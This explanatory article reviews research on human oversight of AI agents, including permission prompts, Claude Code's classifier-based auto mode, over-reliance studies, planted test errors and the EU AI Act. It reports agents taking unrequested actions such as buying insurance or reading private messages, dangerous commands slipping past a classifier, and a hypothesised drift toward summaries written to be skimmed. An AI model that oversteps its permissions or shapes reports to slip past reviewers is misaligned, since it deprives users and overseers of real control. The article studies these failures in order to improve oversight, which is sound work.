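### When the AI passes the decision back

A classifier could refer doubtful actions to the user instead of blocking them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

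People who had to review all 18 actions themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to people, including all seven that overreached. These people still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, even though such actions made up most of what they reviewed.

A third group wrote its own rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. It did worst, blocking about 40%. Its members chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some of this group separately after the first round of recruitment, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

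The 59.6% is far higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. This may be because Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, written in plain language rather than as commands, and more than a third of the actions overreached. The stakes also differed. Most people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but few approved a public post that the user was travelling. Some approvals were probably not mistakes, because people may have welcomed the unrequested action. Human review of individual actions can therefore work much better than it did in Anthropic's study, at least over a short session with readable requests.

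The results also raise a doubt about Claude Code's return to manual approval after repeated blocks. The user has to take over approvals just after the agent has tried several actions that the classifier flagged as dangerous. The unexpected interruption may make the user look closely, or the user may approve actions to get the work moving again. Neither study tested how users respond.

### What users still decide themselves

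Independent commentators accept that the classifier is better than constant prompts but would not rely on it alone. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. He notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode, and wants to find practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Resilient Cyber, writing about the March version, calls per-action approval a formality and recommends combining classifiers with fixed limits, such as a sandbox that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach. A fixed limit does not depend on anyone's judgement of a particular command, though someone has to set it up correctly.

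Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its documentation also says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Some of the customers in Vorwerck's account make similar exceptions. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when working on production systems. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they are sent, and a manager at Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers, so their examples do not show how common such exceptions are.

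## When human review still catches errors

A person who checks an AI's security decisions adds protection only by catching dangerous items that the AI missed, because the AI would have stopped the others anyway. This gives a simple rule for what a reviewer is worth:

value of review = M × c × L − C

M is the number of dangerous items the AI misses, c is the chance that the person catches one of them, L is the average loss each catch prevents, and C is the cost of the review.

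Suppose an AI misses 11 of 100 dangerous actions. A reviewer who catches 5% of the missed actions stops about half an action on average, and one who catches 50% stops five or six. A 5% catch rate is realistic for people who click through prompts, since the testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 6 of the 116 planted commands that auto mode allowed.

A human reviewer helps by catching dangerous actions that the AI misses, so the reviewer's overall catch rate can be misleading. If a reviewer spots 60 of 100 dangerous actions and the AI blocks the same 60, the review adds nothing. A reviewer who spots only 10 is more useful if the AI missed five of them. Reviewers therefore need to pay attention and make different mistakes from the AI's.

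The cost depends on how many items the person has to look at. Suppose the AI approves 100,000 actions, including the 11 dangerous ones, and half of those 11 are among the 1,000 actions that affect live systems:

| What the person reviews | Time per action | Share of misses caught | Total time | Dangerous actions caught | Time per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, quickly | 5 seconds | 5% | 139 hours | 0.55 | 253 hours |
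| Everything, carefully | 30 seconds | 50% | 833 hours | 5.5 | 152 hours |
| Only actions on live systems, carefully | 30 seconds | 50% | 8.3 hours | 2.75 | 3 hours |

The catch rates are invented, but they show why quick review of everything can be a poor bargain even though each click is cheap.

The rule assumes that the reviewer can only add blocks. A reviewer who can also overrule the AI may let dangerous actions through. If the AI correctly blocks 89 dangerous actions and the reviewer releases 5% of them, four or five get through, far more than the half an action that an inattentive reviewer recovers on average.

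### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think about a decision before they can accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea from medicine to AI advice. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time.

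Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs made people answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These are the results for finding the right ingredient to remove:

| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right when the AI was wrong | Right on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
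| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% | 57% |
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |

Forcing recovered almost half of the accuracy people lost when the AI was wrong. But overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies people did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72% without forcing). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

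People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. When Buçinca and colleagues also required the best replacement ingredient, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking.

A newer experiment found a benefit without the loss. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had university students write a short proposal for a data analysis, then gave each student eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. One group of 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason each time.

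Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, while the others accepted 65%. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones (86% versus 81%), though that difference could be due to chance. Many of the reasons were shallow, such as "worth adding", and some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same few words. Tao and colleagues therefore can't say whether writing the reasons made students think or just slowed them down.

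Among students who did not simply accept every suggestion, the median time per suggestion was about 37 seconds when they wrote reasons and 15 seconds when they did not. With half of the suggestions flawed, this meant about 3 minutes of extra work for each additional flaw rejected. If only one suggestion in 1,000 were flawed and people behaved the same way, the extra work would be about 25 hours per additional flaw. Eight decisions are also too few to show whether people would keep writing real reasons after a hundred alerts.

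*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing may worsen automation bias in some settings. However, a review by Raees and Papangelis lists both forcing and second opinions among the measures that improved reliance.

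*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on a task closer to supervising an agent. In the study, 214 people were given five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft. Three of the five contained a planted error, such as an inappropriate step. Before judging the work, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would change if a key step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither.

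People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. Combining the two sets did not help. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that the assumption questions reduced over-reliance most effectively. In the analysis that adjusts for differences between participants, people who answered the assumption questions were less likely to give accurate feedback than people who answered no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so asking users which prompt they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

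In a security operations centre, an analyst could record a verdict on an alert before seeing the AI's. The analyst would then have to investigate each of these alerts without the AI's answer, which uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. This approach makes more sense for a few serious alerts than for the whole queue.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, but it can also show people where to look for errors. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer without checking.

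One study used mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so participants could find the error by following it.

The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50 by 50 squares, people who saw it accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Following a line through a maze that size is easier than solving it. In further experiments, over-reliance fell more when explanations were easier to check, and a highlighted route was easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right, up". Over-reliance also fell when people were paid more for right answers.

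The explanations in these mazes always revealed the AI's errors, and an LLM's explanation may not. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested explanations that real models had written. They gave 80 people ten logic questions from the US law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose questions on which six of the ten answers were right. Each type of support went to 20 people:

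| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only people with the model's explanation scored above the 60% they would have gotten by accepting every answer, but they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

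The same kind of support did not help on visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer alone, then showed them the AI's answer and finally an explanation, which was either text or a heat map. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but confidence increased only after the explanation. This may be because a reader can check a written argument against a written question line by line, but someone reading a paragraph about shapes must still solve most of the puzzle.

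Raw evidence can be more useful than a written explanation if people can reach it easily. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers judged an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open the underlying documents with one click. They named the documents as their most useful source of information whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants used the documents less when they also had a written explanation. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time.

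This suggests showing the two login records and any new email-forwarding rule beside the AI's verdict on an impossible-traveller alert. But the fact-checking experiment relied partly on what people said was useful, and the researchers had already selected the documents.

GitHub's Security Lab looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software. In the interview *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (Zorz, 2026), lab researcher Peter Stöckli says that a person validates every AI-generated report before the lab sends it to the software's maintainers. Each report includes a demonstration of the attack, so maintainers can check the finding without relying on a description. The researchers usually send reports from their own accounts, answer questions and help test the fix.

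Stöckli believes this approach contributes to a 95% fix rate. There is no comparison with unchecked reports, and maintainers may also fix more flaws because the lab helps them. The review is still easy to justify because a few researchers filter out false alarms that would otherwise waste many maintainers' time. But it protects only against false alarms, since a researcher who checks the flaws an AI reports will not necessarily find the ones it overlooked.

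### Feedback and planted tests

People can learn when to doubt an AI only if they find out when it is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received both pay and immediate feedback overrode wrong advice about twice as often as those who received neither. Feedback alone may not be enough, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Its participants did not know whether the AI had been validated, and the researchers think the participants may have assumed it was validated and error-free.

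Security work rarely provides immediate feedback, but an organisation can create some by planting errors. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose putting known mistakes, which they call "canaries", into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses too many could get a break, a different task or more training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, similarly recommends training clinicians with deliberately wrong AI recommendations.

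Researchers have used planted errors to measure over-reliance, as Bono did with phishing emails. Using them regularly as a remedy is still a proposal, and the researchers in these papers did not test whether months of planted errors make reviewers better at catching real ones.

To estimate c in the rule, an organisation has to plant dangerous items that its AI approves. If it plants obvious attacks that the AI would have blocked, reviewers may score well on the test and still catch almost none of the AI's misses. Good sources include past incidents that got through and attacks by the organisation's own red team.

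Estimating how often a reviewer catches errors takes a fair number of items. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. With 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. A small team can pool its results to find out whether review works, but it should be cautious about judging one person on a handful of misses.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs of fatigue, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers might use the data to judge staff. Monitoring can also distort the work, because someone who knows that the system flags quick approvals can leave a prompt open for 20 seconds without reading it.

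### Fewer and larger decisions

An organisation can also ask people for fewer decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent act without approval within set limits, then showing the person a complete unit of work, such as all the changes to a program, instead of interrupting at every step. Related changes are easier to judge together. Software can automatically check things that need no judgement, such as whether a file is inside the project folder.

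There is little direct evidence that people catch danger more often when they review plans than when they answer permission prompts. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but many of the rejected plans may have been safe. The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues shows that people can also accept a flawed plan.

The students' experiment suggests that the number of decisions may matter less than what each one requires. Tao and colleagues gave another group of 62 students a single choice between accepting all eight suggestions, accepting some and rejecting all. About 32% accepted all eight, as did 31% of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately without giving reasons. Among students who had to write reasons, 16% accepted all eight, although the difference from the 31% could be due to chance.

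Asking reviewers to approve several steps as one decision is useful if the organisation gives them time to investigate it. They need to see what the agent will change, which changes are irreversible, and whose data they affect. If nobody has time to read a 40-step plan, approving it all at once is no more careful than approving each step without reading it.

### Whether people should still approve each action

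Many security leaders think approving agents' actions one at a time is becoming obsolete. *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try* (Witts, 2026) reports from a security conference that a breach can now take as little as 30 seconds. Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said there that waiting for a person is "just too slow" in many defensive processes when the attacker is an AI agent. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) also cites scale as a problem, since companies will soon run thousands of agents.

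Speed is a strong reason to let an AI isolate a laptop that has begun to encrypt files. If the alarm is false, an employee loses some working time and the company can reconnect the laptop. Speed is a weaker reason to let an agent delete a customer database, because few legitimate deletions have to happen within 30 seconds.

Mitchell and colleagues think the greater danger is that people will lose the ability to step in. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over in the rare and difficult cases the machine can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make this worse, because people have to follow long sequences of actions they did not plan.

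They also hypothesize a feedback loop in training, but do not demonstrate that it has happened. If a company trains its models on users' approvals, a tired person's quick "yes" counts as a success. The models may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as it works, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. They also dispute the objection that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has shown this, and that some failures will remain because a system with many users has to deal with conflicting needs.

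The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders want agents to have permissions limited to their tasks, with audit trails and human oversight for high-risk actions. ISACA's *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here* describes a similar model, in which an agent must get a person's cryptographic signature before it transfers money, deploys code or opens sensitive data. Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need it.

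People still disagree about whether organisations will keep staff who are able to intervene. An analyst who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day gets little practice at investigating, so the worry about lost skill supports regular unaided work more than it supports adding approval prompts. Staff also need the authority and the means to stop an agent. In an ISACA poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour, though an hour is too long if an attacker needs less than a minute.

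*Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a survey that seems to show companies bringing people back into testing. Cobalt, a security-testing company, surveyed about 450 cybersecurity professionals in 2025 and again in 2026. The share whose organisations relied entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% to 9%. In 2026, 47% preferred a hybrid of AI and people, up 22 percentage points, and 78% said fully automated tools had missed critical vulnerabilities.

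Cobalt sells testing that involves human experts, so it benefits from this conclusion. The survey records what respondents do and believe, not how many flaws each method finds. Human testers miss critical vulnerabilities too, and Muncaster gives no comparable figure for them. The share using automation for low-risk environments also rose by 22 points to 47%. The figures for the hybrid model are the same, so both may describe the same answer to one question. If so, respondents still use automation, but in environments where mistakes do less harm.

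### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, whereas over-reliance can happen in a single decision. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish between losing a narrow skill to a reliable tool, such as mental arithmetic to a calculator, and losing broader abilities such as critical reasoning. The broader loss is more worrying because LLMs are less reliable than calculators, and because people need those abilities to notice when an LLM is wrong.

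Mitchell and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that AI use may weaken human review. It includes studies that link extended AI use to weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance, and reports from developers who feel distant from the code they have to review. It also includes a brain-scanning study that found reduced connectivity in people who wrote essays with an LLM. But reduced connectivity during an assisted task does not show that a person has lost the ability to do it alone.

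A direct test would be to measure how well security analysts work without AI, give a random half of them an AI assistant for a year, and then measure all of them again without it. The papers by Ibrahim et al. and Mitchell et al. are reviews and arguments, and neither contains such an experiment.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammogram study in which the least experienced radiologists were still right about 20% of the time when the supposed AI was wrong, and the most experienced about 45%. If the same rates held for security reviewers, the least experienced would catch about two of the 11 dangerous actions the AI missed, and the most experienced about five. Losing that expertise would then let through about three more dangerous actions for every 100. This is only a rough illustration, because the study compared different radiologists and did not follow anyone whose skill declined.

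Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their underlying task without AI, and that organisations rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work. For a security team, that might mean investigating a random sample of alerts each week without seeing the AI's verdicts, which would also give an independent estimate of the AI's miss rate. They also say that reviewers should not benefit from the approval. A developer with a deadline, for example, has a reason to approve the agent's code that a colleague from another team doesn't have.

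### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system.

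The EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. It does not generally require a person to approve each action. But when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exemptions from this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

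Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard, since warning Skitka's students about it reduced their errors of commission but not their errors of omission. Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that rules like Article 14 list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at every decision. A company could show more convincingly that it meets the requirement by planting errors and recording how many its overseers catch, but Article 14 does not require that test.

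These rules probably don't cover most of the AI tools that developers and security analysts use. High-risk systems are mainly those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, and those used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and the safe operation of critical infrastructure. The Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of that infrastructure. A coding assistant or alert-triage tool is therefore not usually high-risk. A tool that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour might be, because the list covers the management of workers.

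The requirements do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.
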